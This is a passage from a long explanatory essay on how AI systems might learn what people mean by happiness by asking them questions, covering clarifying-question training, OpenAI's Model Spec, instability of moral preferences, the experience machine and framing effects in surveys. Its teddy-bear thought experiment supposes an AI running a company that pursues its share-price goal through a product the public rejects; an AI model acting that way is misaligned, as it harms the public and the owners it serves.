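| CIGAsk without the reward for useful questions | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| CIGAsk without the bonus for asking at the right time | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |

The model that decided for itself asked more often about clear queries than about ambiguous ones. Training reversed this, although the best version still asked needless questions about a quarter of the clear queries. When Li and colleagues let the model judge its own questions with its current, changing estimates instead of using the frozen copy, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous queries. They tested the method only on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so plain instructions may not fail with much larger ones.

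These tests give limited guidance on questions about welfare. The financial question leaves out the year, which the user knows. The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, play the user and told it what the user wanted, so it could always supply the year. The second reward can't be calculated without a known correct answer, and nobody has one for the woman with amnesia.

A subtler problem with the bonus is that it depends on people marking in advance which queries are ambiguous. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model inherits these judgements. If the people marking the queries had never thought about memory, they would mark "Is this contented woman happy?" as clear, and the training would penalise the model for asking about her. The contrast between vague and specific questions probably applies here too. In the care home, asking "Can you tell me more about what happiness means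 to you?" is as vague as asking for more context.

### Rules that developers set for asking

AI companies also write down when they want their models to ask questions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warned that a model told to clean up a computer desktop might delete all the files. It said the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This is close to choosing questions by what is at stake, because the model has no reason to ask about an assumption that doesn't affect its actions.

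OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Under the new version, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should cover every interpretation of an ambiguous request if it can, and check with the user if it expects that they might regret the request on reflection. A model can cover both interpretations of a question about a table by giving the figures for both years, but this doesn't work for Beth, because the home has to either send her the actor or not.

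An OpenAI principle that Mowshowitz quotes conflicts with choosing questions by information gain. A model may help users think about what they would want on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have already made. A system that was 99% sure how Beth's neighbours would answer would expect to gain only 0.08 bits by asking them, and would probably skip the question. Under OpenAI's principle, it should still let the neighbours decide, because the decision is theirs.

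Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The Model Spec also describes an aim, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI admits the models people now use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### Showing people what is at issue

A system can pick the right case to ask about and still describe it badly. It might tell people that a resident enjoyed her lunch, smiled at her visitors and says she is happy, and then ask whether she is. Almost everyone would say yes. If the resident is the woman with amnesia, the system would record that contentment counts as happiness even without memory, although they were thinking of somebody who could remember her lunch. Choosing questions by information gain doesn't prevent this, because the formula assumes that the person and the system have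 the same case in mind.

The second stage of Armstrong's research programme addresses this problem. Once the system recognises that a situation is new in a way that matters, it has to work out which values and concepts are relevant. It can then ask a question that helps people understand the situation, so that they don't simply defer to the machine. In *Value generalisation 2: the missing hole in AIs' abilities* (2026), Armstrong argues that current language models are good at weighing the right considerations once they have them, but unreliable at selecting them. He points out that a writer can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal, by leaving out the central facts and dwelling on minor ones.

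One commenter on that essay said the descriptions were too thin. A language model reading a short phrase gets far less information than a person looking at the scene, which would explain why it can miss a plucked chicken. Armstrong agreed that a good enough scene describer would solve that case, but replied that describing scenes correctly is itself an unsolved problem. The same dispute applies when the system describes the situation itself. A video of the woman at lunch would contain far more information than a sentence about her, but it wouldn't show that she will forget the meal by evening.

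A better question would include the memory loss and the reason it might matter, which is that some people would count the pleasure as happiness while it lasted, and others think happiness depends on a life one can look back on. It would also give the decision that depends on the answer, which in the earlier example was whether the home may take the pianist's visit away from her. People could then see that they were being asked for more than a definition.

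No system can yet reliably choose which question to ask. Armstrong lists solutions to all three stages among his programme's intended results. The second stage is circular in the same way as the first, because the system needs some idea of what people care about before it can decide which facts to put in the question.

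## What people can say about lives no one has lived

Suppose the system in the care home fairly describes the woman with amnesia to three of her neighbours, including that she will forget her lunch by evening, and asks them whether her contentment counts as happiness. The plan still depends on the neighbours having an answer. The system treats the weight of each reading as the probability that people meant it, which assumes that they meant one of them.

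Dora visits the woman every day and takes care over the woman's lunches. She clearly thinks those hours matter, but she has never put the thought into words, and the word "happiness" makes her hesitate. Edith has never considered such a case. She thinks of her grandmother, then of a film she once saw, and forms an opinion while she is talking, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Frank has thought about memory and contentment for years. He could extend the word "happiness" either way, and he doesn't believe either choice would be a mistake.

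All three may hesitate and then say yes, but the system should treat their answers differently. It could learn what Dora thinks by asking a better question or watching what she does. Edith needs time, so the system should give her first reply little weight. More questions won't help with Frank, because there is no fact about which reading is his. Giving each reading a weight of 0.5 would wrongly treat the matter as if there were one.

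Companies face a similar problem when they train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of these ratings express no preference at all, because people without a view will still give a rating. They propose checking whether a rating stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related attitudes. In their data, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But an inconsistent rater may be an Edith or a Frank rather than someone with no view. Consistency can also mislead, because a neighbour who always takes "happy" to mean "cheerful" would give the same answer every time while misunderstanding the question.

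### The semi-sentient teddy bears

Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a case meant to leave readers without a ready answer. An AI runs a company, and its makers have trained it on good and bad business decisions to raise the share price. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which act as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting, having planned everything that follows. The public recoils, the government bans further production and the company closes. The shareholders gain prestige from owning the only such bears in existence, and the bears turn out to be supportive listeners who are excellent at running their owners' social media accounts.

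Two concepts have splintered here. The shareholders' benefit no longer matches the share price, but someone could estimate what a bear is worth to its owner and compare that with the loss. It is harder to say whether anyone should make such bears at all. Armstrong feels uneasy about the brain tissue, but he notes that people already have relationships with less sentient beings, such as pets. He would want to know whether the bears can suffer and whether they want anything. He thinks he could decide either way, and that a person's answer may depend a lot on which analogy they come to first or how they heard about the bears.

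This doesn't alarm him much. He argues that people extend their values in contingent ways but rarely in disastrous ones, at least when they have to carry out their plans. Hardly anyone concludes, for example, that hacking the stock ticker is the moral way to raise a share price. He concedes that people are more likely than AIs to end up with actively evil values, while AIs are more likely to be lethally indifferent.

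If Armstrong is right, asking people becomes easier to defend, because the system would need only one of several answers about the bears that people could live with, rather than the one correct answer. But he offers the claim as an impression and doesn't test it against history. Such a test would be hard to interpret anyway, because the people who look back on an old extension of values have usually inherited it. A society that decided long ago that contented servants needed no wages might well remember this as a sensible decision. People have also tended to extend their values slowly, with time to look at the first few cases, argue about them and change course. A system that asked once and then made a million bears would act on an answer that could have been different, without that chance to correct it.

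### How often people give the same answer twice

Psychologists have known for decades that people can form a preference while answering, even about something as familiar as money. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many students chose the safer bet but later named a higher selling price for the riskier one, and 127 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

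If the students had been looking up a stored preference, the two methods should have shown the same preference. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, Slovic later explained the mismatch by proposing that people build a preference from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. Naming a price makes the size of the prize seem relevant. We have little reason to expect people's preferences about contentment without memory to be more settled.

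Lichtenstein and Slovic changed the form of the question between the two answers, but a simpler check is to ask the same question again later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and included the same six pairs of patients in each. In one of the hard pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second was obese, would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years.

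Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, used dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts scored a set of proposals and rescored some of them about three months later.

| Study | People analysed | Time between answers | How often answers changed |
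|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger experiment | 52 | sessions over two weeks | 12–14% departed from the person's usual choice in hard cases, 1% or less in clear ones |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | three to five sessions over up to two weeks | 6–20%, depending on the case |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288 | 6–8 days | 14% moved to the opposite verdict |
| *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* | a group of experts | about three months | 62.5% of scores moved by one point |

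The figures measure slightly different things. A person who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time would contradict herself about 24% of the time if asked twice, and a one-point change in a score is milder than a reversal. The result for experts may also rest on very few scores, since all the reported percentages are multiples of one eighth.

People hardly ever changed their answers to the easy kidney questions, so they were clearly not answering at random. Their answers became less stable the closer the two patients were in priority by the person's own standards. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because on the hard pair described above, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than over the rest (9.1 seconds).

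This pattern is a problem for a system that chooses its questions by expected information gain, because the cases on which its readings disagree are likely to be hard for people to decide too. If people's answers matched what they meant only 86% of the time, the question about Arthur would yield 0.42 bits instead of a full bit, and the system would need more questions to learn as much.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session, and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, only a little more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from the modelling, since models of an imaginary participant who followed one rule perfectly agreed only 88.6% of the time. The participants were members of the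 public with nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might be more consistent.

It would be good if people changed their answers because they had thought the matter over. To check whether they had, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round. Reasoned changes ought to last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse it again. Only 16.2% said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Most participants who changed sides seem to have been more like Edith than like someone who had found a better argument.

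When people's answers change over time, a system also has no obvious answer to follow. Keswani and colleagues found that many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. These people might have been working out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or they might have been tired, in which case their earlier answers would be better. It's impossible to tell which from their choices alone, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Models trained on each person's choices also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

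*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events partly by whether the person still endorses it at some final date, given whatever preferences they have by then. This makes sense for somebody who resents physiotherapy in March and is grateful for it in June. But the result depends on the date chosen, and a changed person may approve of things that the earlier person had good reason to refuse. The method also works poorly for the woman with amnesia, who by evening can't endorse or regret her lunch because she doesn't know it happened.

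### Looking for a better judge

If people's ordinary answers are unstable, perhaps someone better placed could settle the matter. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described such a judge in *Utilitarianism*. According to Sumner (1996), Mill apparently thought that only happiness is good in itself and that happiness is pleasure. He also thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others. To compare two pleasures, he proposed consulting people who had experienced and could appreciate both. If all or almost all of them decidedly preferred one, and not because they felt morally obliged to, it was the more desirable.

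The usual objection to Mill's test is that experience changes the judge. A lover of poetry who spends a month in idleness learns what idleness is like for a lover of poetry, which may be quite different from what it is like for everyone else. Mill's defenders can reply that the test requires near unanimity. If experience leads the judges to different verdicts, the test gives no result, which is better than a wrong one. Anyone who rejects the judges altogether also has to name better ones, and people who have tried only one of the two pleasures hardly qualify.

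Neither side can use the test on the woman with amnesia. A judge would have to compare a pleasant afternoon that she remembers with one that she doesn't, and she can't recall the second one to compare it. Patients who stay awake under sedation and remember none of it come fairly close to being such judges, but they know about those hours only because somebody told them. The test can't be used on lives that nobody has lived either, because no one has experienced them.

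The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't fill this gap by imagining the life instead. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the standard way, a person has to estimate how good each outcome would be for her.
2. For some outcomes, that depends on what the experience is like.
3. If the experience is of a new kind, she can't know what it is like until she has had it.
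4. She therefore can't make the estimate, and the standard way of choosing breaks down.

Paul adds that such an experience may change what a person cares about. In her best-known example, someone can choose to become a vampire. This person's friends have all done it and recommend it, but they now judge by a vampire's standards. Paul thinks the choice to become a parent is similar.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, has the most practical reply. A person who doesn't know how much she would enjoy an outcome can treat this like any other unknown, by assigning probabilities to the possible values based on what other people report and then calculating as usual. This works well for parenthood because there are billions of parents to ask, although she still has to decide how similar they are to her. With a new kind of mind, there are no such reports, and the probabilities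 would be little more than guesses. Surveys about the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they wanted, have the same weakness, since nobody has been inside one.

However, Paul's argument applies only to judgements that depend on what a life feels like. People can object to having an actor pose as Beth's grandson without knowing how her afternoons feel, because they are objecting to the deception. Similarly, the neighbours know well enough what an enjoyable lunch is like. They are unsure whether forgetting it matters, and they might still be unsure after having the experience themselves.

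### The fully informed self

A more ambitious idea is to ask what people would want if they knew everything relevant. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) explains how philosophers arrived at it. Something isn't good for a person just because she wants it, since she may want a drug without knowing what it will do to her. Philosophers therefore turned to what she would want if she had full information, could understand it and had experienced the lives open to her. But a labourer's fully informed self might have learned to love proving theorems, and that wouldn't make theorems good for the labourer. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. On his view, what is good for the labourer is what his informed self would want him to want, given the labourer's actual situation.

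Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in an article a year later, deny that such an adviser could exist. The adviser would have to know what each life is like for the person living it, and reading a description isn't enough, so she would have to live all of them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, describes the two ways of doing this that Sobel considers.

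In the first, the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But her memories would change what the later lives were like. She could never find out how it feels to live from one hour to the next like the woman with amnesia, because she would remember every previous life.

In the second, she forgets each life before she begins the next and gets all her memories back at the end. She has now lived every life as its owner would. But suppose she lives one life as a nun and another as a gambler, and judges both lives during each. The nun's and the gambler's verdicts will probably conflict, and neither has more information than the other. Shemmer says the core of the objection is that the adviser would need to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time. Rosati adds that people could reasonably ignore such an adviser on the ground that this all-knowing being isn't really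 them.

Gwern replies that the argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes. Any moral system will get some cases wrong, so a good adviser could be fallible too. Readers of the essay then argued about how much this helps. One imagined Alice, who spends her single day of life with a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by baboons, and found it easy to judge that Alice had the better life. Another answered that it is also easy to see that some computer programs will stop, although Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. Both points seem correct. People can compare many lives easily, but there would be no reason to consult them about a case as easy as Alice and Bob.

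The best reply came from a third reader. If some of a person's informed selves would recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for her. A theory of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head as bald or not bald. This reply saves the theory, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that Frank may have understood the situation perfectly, and that full information could leave his position unchanged.

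It is also unclear why better-informed answers should count for more. David Enoch, a philosopher whom Gwern quotes, compares them to the reading on a watch. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. Likewise, if people's verdicts determine what counts as happiness, it is hard to say what a more careful verdict would be closer to. A system that gives people more facts and time before they answer needs a reason other than accuracy, such as people's right to make an informed decision.

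People can disagree with themselves even about quite ordinary lives. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, describes Jackie, who thinks her life is a great success, mainly because of her marriage. She doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in exactly this position and judges the woman's life pitiable, then discovers the truth about her own marriage the same afternoon. She may now decide that her own life isn't pitiable after all, because it also contains friendships, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued. Campbell doesn't claim to know whether her judgement in the cinema was impartial or merely cold, or whether her judgement at home is wiser or merely self-protective. A system would therefore record different verdicts depending on whether it asked people about strangers or about themselves.

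### What outsiders predict and insiders report

A system can't consult anyone's fully informed self, but it can ask people to predict how a new life would feel. Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* reviews research on such predictions. The main finding is that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect their feelings. Someone who imagines losing a job, for example, thinks about the loss and forgets both the rest of her life and her ability to come to terms with it.

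Linda Levine and colleagues challenged this finding in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012). In many of the experiments, researchers first asked people how they would feel if something happened, such as their candidate losing an election, and people naturally took this to mean how they would feel about the election. Afterwards, the researchers asked how they felt in general. When Levine and colleagues matched the two questions, people predicted the intensity of their feelings much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error also appears in studies without the mismatch. The dispute is partly about how large the error is for ordinary events such as elections and exams. Even if Levine is entirely right, people's skill at predicting their reaction to an exam gives little reason to trust their predictions about a life without memory.

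Serious illness is a better comparison, because healthy people have to judge a life they have never led. In a 1978 study, David Sackett and George Torrance used a scale on which death is 0 and full health is 1. The public put life on dialysis at 0.39, and dialysis patients put it at 0.56. Either group could be wrong, because healthy people may overlook how well patients adapt and patients may have lowered their standards. People who have recovered come closest to Mill's judges, but their ratings may not settle the question. When Dylan Smith and colleagues surveyed current and former colostomy patients in 2006, the former patients rated life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, lower than current patients did.

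People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost entirely paralysed and unable to speak, usually after damage to the brainstem. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they became ill. Of the 65 people in the analysis, 47 gave a rating of 0 or higher, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

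Newspapers could fairly report that 72% of locked-in patients in the survey were happy, but that figure leaves out 103 members of the patients' association. Seventy-seven never replied, and the researchers excluded another 26 because their answers were incomplete. Those 26 had less education and more physical pain than the people in the analysis. The true figure for the association could be anywhere from 28%, if none of the 103 were happy, to 89%, if all of them were. Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely biases made the patients look happier than they were. Members of an association may be less isolated than other patients, and needing a carer's help to fill in the form might have made it awkward to complain.

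Happiness was more common among people who had been locked in for longer. This could mean that patients adapt, or that unhappy patients die sooner. Following the same people over time can help to separate these explanations. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed a group of patients for six years. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, which summarises the results, reports that nearly 75% of the 39 patients had a stable or improved quality of life. Those who had died by the second survey could not take part, so the study doesn't fully rule out the second explanation. Still, a review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, found that patients' quality of life tends to be better than carers and relatives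 assume, so a system that asked only outsiders would probably underrate it.

In the survey, only about half of the patients who called themselves happy wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the word "happy" harder to interpret. They deliberately let patients decide whether to rate how they felt or how meaningful their lives were. Two patients who both answered +3 could therefore have meant different things by happiness, and readers couldn't tell from the number alone.

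### Asking whoever has lived the nearest life

If people predict their own feelings badly, they could ask someone who has already had the experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested this with two small experiments. In the first, according to Time magazine, each participant was a woman about to have a five-minute speed date with a male student. Beforehand, she received either his photograph and a short profile or another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. Each participant then predicted how much she would enjoy her own date.

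The women predicted their own enjoyment more accurately from the stranger's rating than from the information about the man. The analysis covers only 25 of them, but a second experiment had the same result. In it, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's assessment of them. Lambert (2010), in *Pleasure by Proxy*, puts the gain in accuracy at 30 to 60 percent. Participants in both experiments wrongly believed that information about the event itself would help them more. The researchers later reported to the National Science Foundation that they had replicated the results in Korea and that strangers' reports were as useful as friends'.

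When people already lead a particular kind of life, this is a good reason to ask them about it. A system estimating how enjoyable life with locked-in syndrome is should ask patients before the public. It should also ask them about the present. Lambert quotes Gilbert's warning that people are very poor at remembering how happy they were, and his view that the only question about happiness they answer correctly is how happy they are now.

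The method works because the two people are alike and the event is nearly the same for both. When nobody has lived a life like the one being considered, a system has to pick the most similar life that someone has lived, and it can't do this without knowing which differences matter. The closest match to a semi-sentient teddy bear might be a pet dog, a paid companion or a patient with a brain injury. Each resembles the bear in a different way, and someone who already knew which resemblance mattered would hardly need to ask. The system could make a single bear and question it, but it would then have made the bear before knowing whether it should, and it would be questioning something the company had designed to be agreeable.

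Even someone who reports their own experience perfectly can answer only part of the question. The woman with amnesia leads the life that puzzles her neighbours, and she can tell the system at lunchtime that she is enjoying herself. Her report shows how much pleasure she feels, but her neighbours never doubted the pleasure. They still have to decide whether it counts once she has forgotten it.

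## How wording and order change the answer

Even a system with no stake in the answer must decide which facts to mention, which option to present as the existing arrangement, what to ask first and which replies to accept. Each of these choices can produce a framing effect, which is a change in the answer caused by describing the same case differently.

It can be hard to tell whether two questions describe the same case. The care home could ask Beth's neighbours whether to hire an actor to play a lonely woman's grandson, and also whether to take away the "grandson" Beth already loves. Many neighbours might say no both times. If they just dislike change, the system has found a framing effect. But they may think that ending an attachment is crueller than never starting it, in which case the questions describe different situations and both answers are sensible.

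### The experience machine

Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether readers would plug into an imaginary "experience machine" for life, and philosophers have discussed the question ever since. Users would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, enjoying whatever experiences they chose and believing they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and many philosophers took the refusal to refute hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. A system could ask about the machine to clarify what someone means by happiness, because the machine offers a lot of felt pleasure and very little else.

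Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's question to 79 first-year students in New Zealand. Sixty-six of them, or 84%, chose reality.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in North Carolina, reversed the question by asking students whether they would want to be unplugged from a machine they were already in. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man in sunglasses comes to your door and explains that your brain has been plugged into a machine by mistake and your whole life so far has been a computer program. One group of students was told nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

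Weijers wanted a version in which neither option was the familiar one. He described a stranger named Boris who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Students had to say which choice would be best for Boris himself.

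Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made the two lives equally enjoyable. Weijers later went back to offering the machine to the reader, and tested the scenario with and without an extra paragraph in which all the reader's friends and family have already plugged into their own machines.

| Version of the question | Study | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
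| Nozick's original | Weijers | 79 | 84% |
| You are already connected; nothing about real life | De Brigard | about 24 | 54% |
| You are already connected; real life is in prison | De Brigard | 24 | 13% |
| You are already connected; real life is rich and in Monaco | De Brigard | about 24 | 50% |
| Boris, who enjoys the machine more | Weijers | 77 | 45.5% |
| Boris, who enjoys both lives equally | Rowland | 81 | 90% |
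| A machine offered to you | Weijers | 140 | 58% |
| A machine offered to you; friends and family have plugged in | Weijers | 101 | 32% |

A system that asked only one of these questions could conclude that nearly everyone values reality or that hardly anyone does.

De Brigard's groups were so small that the difference between 54% and 50% is one student, and a result of 50% among 24 people is compatible with anything from about 31% to 69% among similar students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the effect of his reversal as a drop to 13%, but that figure is for the students who would have woken up in prison. The 54% is a fairer comparison with Nozick's question. De Brigard didn't test the original question, though, so even this comparison is between different students in different countries.

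### Bias or a different question

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Psychologists have good evidence for it in ordinary choices. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which students who filled in a survey received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. About half should have preferred the other gift, but only about 10% accepted a free swap. In a study of electricity customers, one group had a reliable, expensive service and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60% of each group preferred the service they already had, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

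If people prefer to keep the life they have, just as people given a mug prefer to keep it, they will refuse both to enter the experience machine and to leave it. De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

Rowland argues that many of the answers differ because the questions differ. Suppose someone thinks contact with reality is worth 2 points of enjoyment on a 10-point scale. If Boris would enjoy both lives equally, she chooses reality for him. If his enjoyment would be 8 in the machine and 4 in reality, she chooses the machine, because 8 is more than 4 + 2. She has given opposite answers without changing her mind or making a mistake. The same reasoning explains why most of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison.

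It doesn't explain the gap between Nozick's question and Weijers's version of Boris. Both machines offer much more enjoyment than reality, so a person who would send Boris into one should be willing to enter one herself. But 84% chose reality for themselves and only 45.5% chose it for Boris.

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) breaks this gap into three steps. Rewriting Nozick's story to remove distractions moved about 16% of answers toward the machine. Asking about a stranger instead of the reader moved another 12%, and giving the stranger a history in both the machine and real life moved 12% more. Only the last step was designed to isolate the effect of the status quo, and it accounts for less than a third of the total shift.

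According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's experience machine gave reasons that his description had ruled out, such as a fear that it would break down. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out of the tank every two years to choose their next experiences, as people do in the 1974 version. That is a reason to refuse that version of the machine, but it has nothing to do with whether reality matters.

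Basil Smith, another philosopher, explained what looked like status quo bias differently. People who leave the life they know lose their friends and home, and it is rational to want to keep them. Weijers (2019) reports a test of this idea in *There's No Place Like Home*, shown in the last two rows of the table. Once friends and family had all plugged in, the share who would accept the machine rose from 42% to 68%, even though only real life had changed, by becoming much lonelier. Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does, though some who stayed out may have hoped to make new, real friends.

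Acceptance also rose sharply, from 29% to 53%, when Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. The pill is more familiar, but it also changes the offer, because someone who takes it still sees the real world and just enjoys it more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats it as a separate thought experiment.

Most of the large differences in the table have a reasonable explanation, because the case changed along with the wording. The difference between answers about oneself and answers about a stranger is the hardest to explain this way. If the machine would be best for Boris, it is unclear why it wouldn't be best for a reader with similar prospects. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to do much to prevent inconsistent answers. Guido Löhr gave several versions of the machine to philosophers and to members of the public, and found the philosophers only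 slightly more consistent.

### Facts that a description leaves out

Weijers argues that philosophers' habit of keeping examples short, so that irrelevant details can't influence anyone, backfires. People match an unfamiliar situation to the nearest thing they have experienced, which brings in details the example never mentioned. A reader who has spent time in intensive care may picture the experience machine's tank as a hospital bed, and feel about the machine what she felt there. If a system's question is short, people fill in the missing details themselves, and their answers don't show which details they used.

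A description can also leave out the one fact that matters. Armstrong described a plucked chicken without identifying it as one, and this fooled Claude Fable 5. The details in the prompt were true, and Claude reasoned quite carefully from them. It correctly pointed out that the scientist's definition of a human didn't include size, colour or intelligence, and that any definition that excluded small or slow people would be a bad one.

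Armstrong says that people in a real debate keep checking whether the words fit the situation, by asking for more details or arguing about the terms. The neighbours of the woman with amnesia can't do this when they answer a yes-or-no question about her.

Even a fair description containing only true facts has to put one of them first, and that choice can affect what people compare the situation to. People might compare Armstrong's teddy bears to pets or to servants who can't leave. They might also object that making the bears starts a slippery slope, or welcome them as an early warning of what such companies can do. Pets would come to mind if the description began with the comfort the bears give their owners, but not if it began in the laboratory.

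Moral facts are especially awkward to handle because they affect whether people call someone happy, yet a psychologist who studies happiness would usually leave them out, since they don't describe how a person feels. *True Happiness* (2017), by Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, found that when two people have the same feelings and are equally satisfied with their lives, participants are less willing to say that the one who lives immorally is happy. Academics who study happiness showed the same effect. The researchers tested whether participants were assuming that bad people feel worse, but this did not explain the result. Earlier work by Phillips and others found no such effect for the word "unhappy", so a system might get different verdicts on the same life depending on whether it asks if someone is happy or if she is unhappy.

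If Phillips and colleagues are right, leaving out the moral facts can change people's answers. Suppose the system tells the neighbours that Carl enjoys his days and has good friends, but not that he paid for his comfortable room by swindling pensioners. They call him happy, and the system counts this as evidence for what they mean by the word, even though some of them would have said he wasn't happy if they had known about the swindling.

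Designers could tell people to set morality aside. Experimenters have tried this with the machine by asking what is best for Boris "for himself". But the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement still influences the answers, because only a real life can do some good in the world. The encyclopedia article compares the instruction to telling jurors to suspend their moral reaction to a violent crime. Some people can't do it, and for others, happiness without the moral part may be a different concept from the one the system is supposed to learn.

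The scale of a question can also bring in morality. Kimberly Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives pure, constant pleasure and no simulated life. Only 5.3% agreed that this was a good future that we should want to achieve. The result might reflect what the students thought about pleasure, but it might also reflect what they thought anyone was entitled to do to a whole world. A system planning large changes would need to know which.

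People's general principles don't settle these cases either. Weijers says that non-philosophers answer confidently when he asks whether an event can make their lives worse if they never experience any of its effects. But they often contradict themselves when he then asks about an insult behind their back that never affects them. The neighbours could agree that what Beth doesn't know can't hurt her, and then object to the actor.

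### What people were thinking about just before

The order of questions can change the answers even when the wording stays the same. The best-known demonstration is *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987), published in a journal the next year as *Priming and communication*. Students at the University of Illinois said how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two answers, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

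| Order of the questions | Students | Correlation between dating and happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness first | 60 | −0.12 |
| Dating first | 60 | 0.66 |
| Dating first, after an introduction that presented both as parts of well-being | 60 | 0.15 |

According to Strack and colleagues, the rise occurred because students who had just counted their dates had that number in mind and used it to judge their lives. The introduction weakened the effect because people ordinarily try not to repeat themselves in conversation. If a friend asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?", the second question is probably about the children. Students who saw the two questions as a pair seem to have taken "life in general" to mean everything apart from dating.

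The average level of happiness was about the same in all three groups, so the differences between them would not matter to a survey measuring only the average. But they would badly mislead a system meant to find out what happiness consists of, because one group's answers would suggest that dating is a large part of happiness and another's that dating has nothing to do with it.

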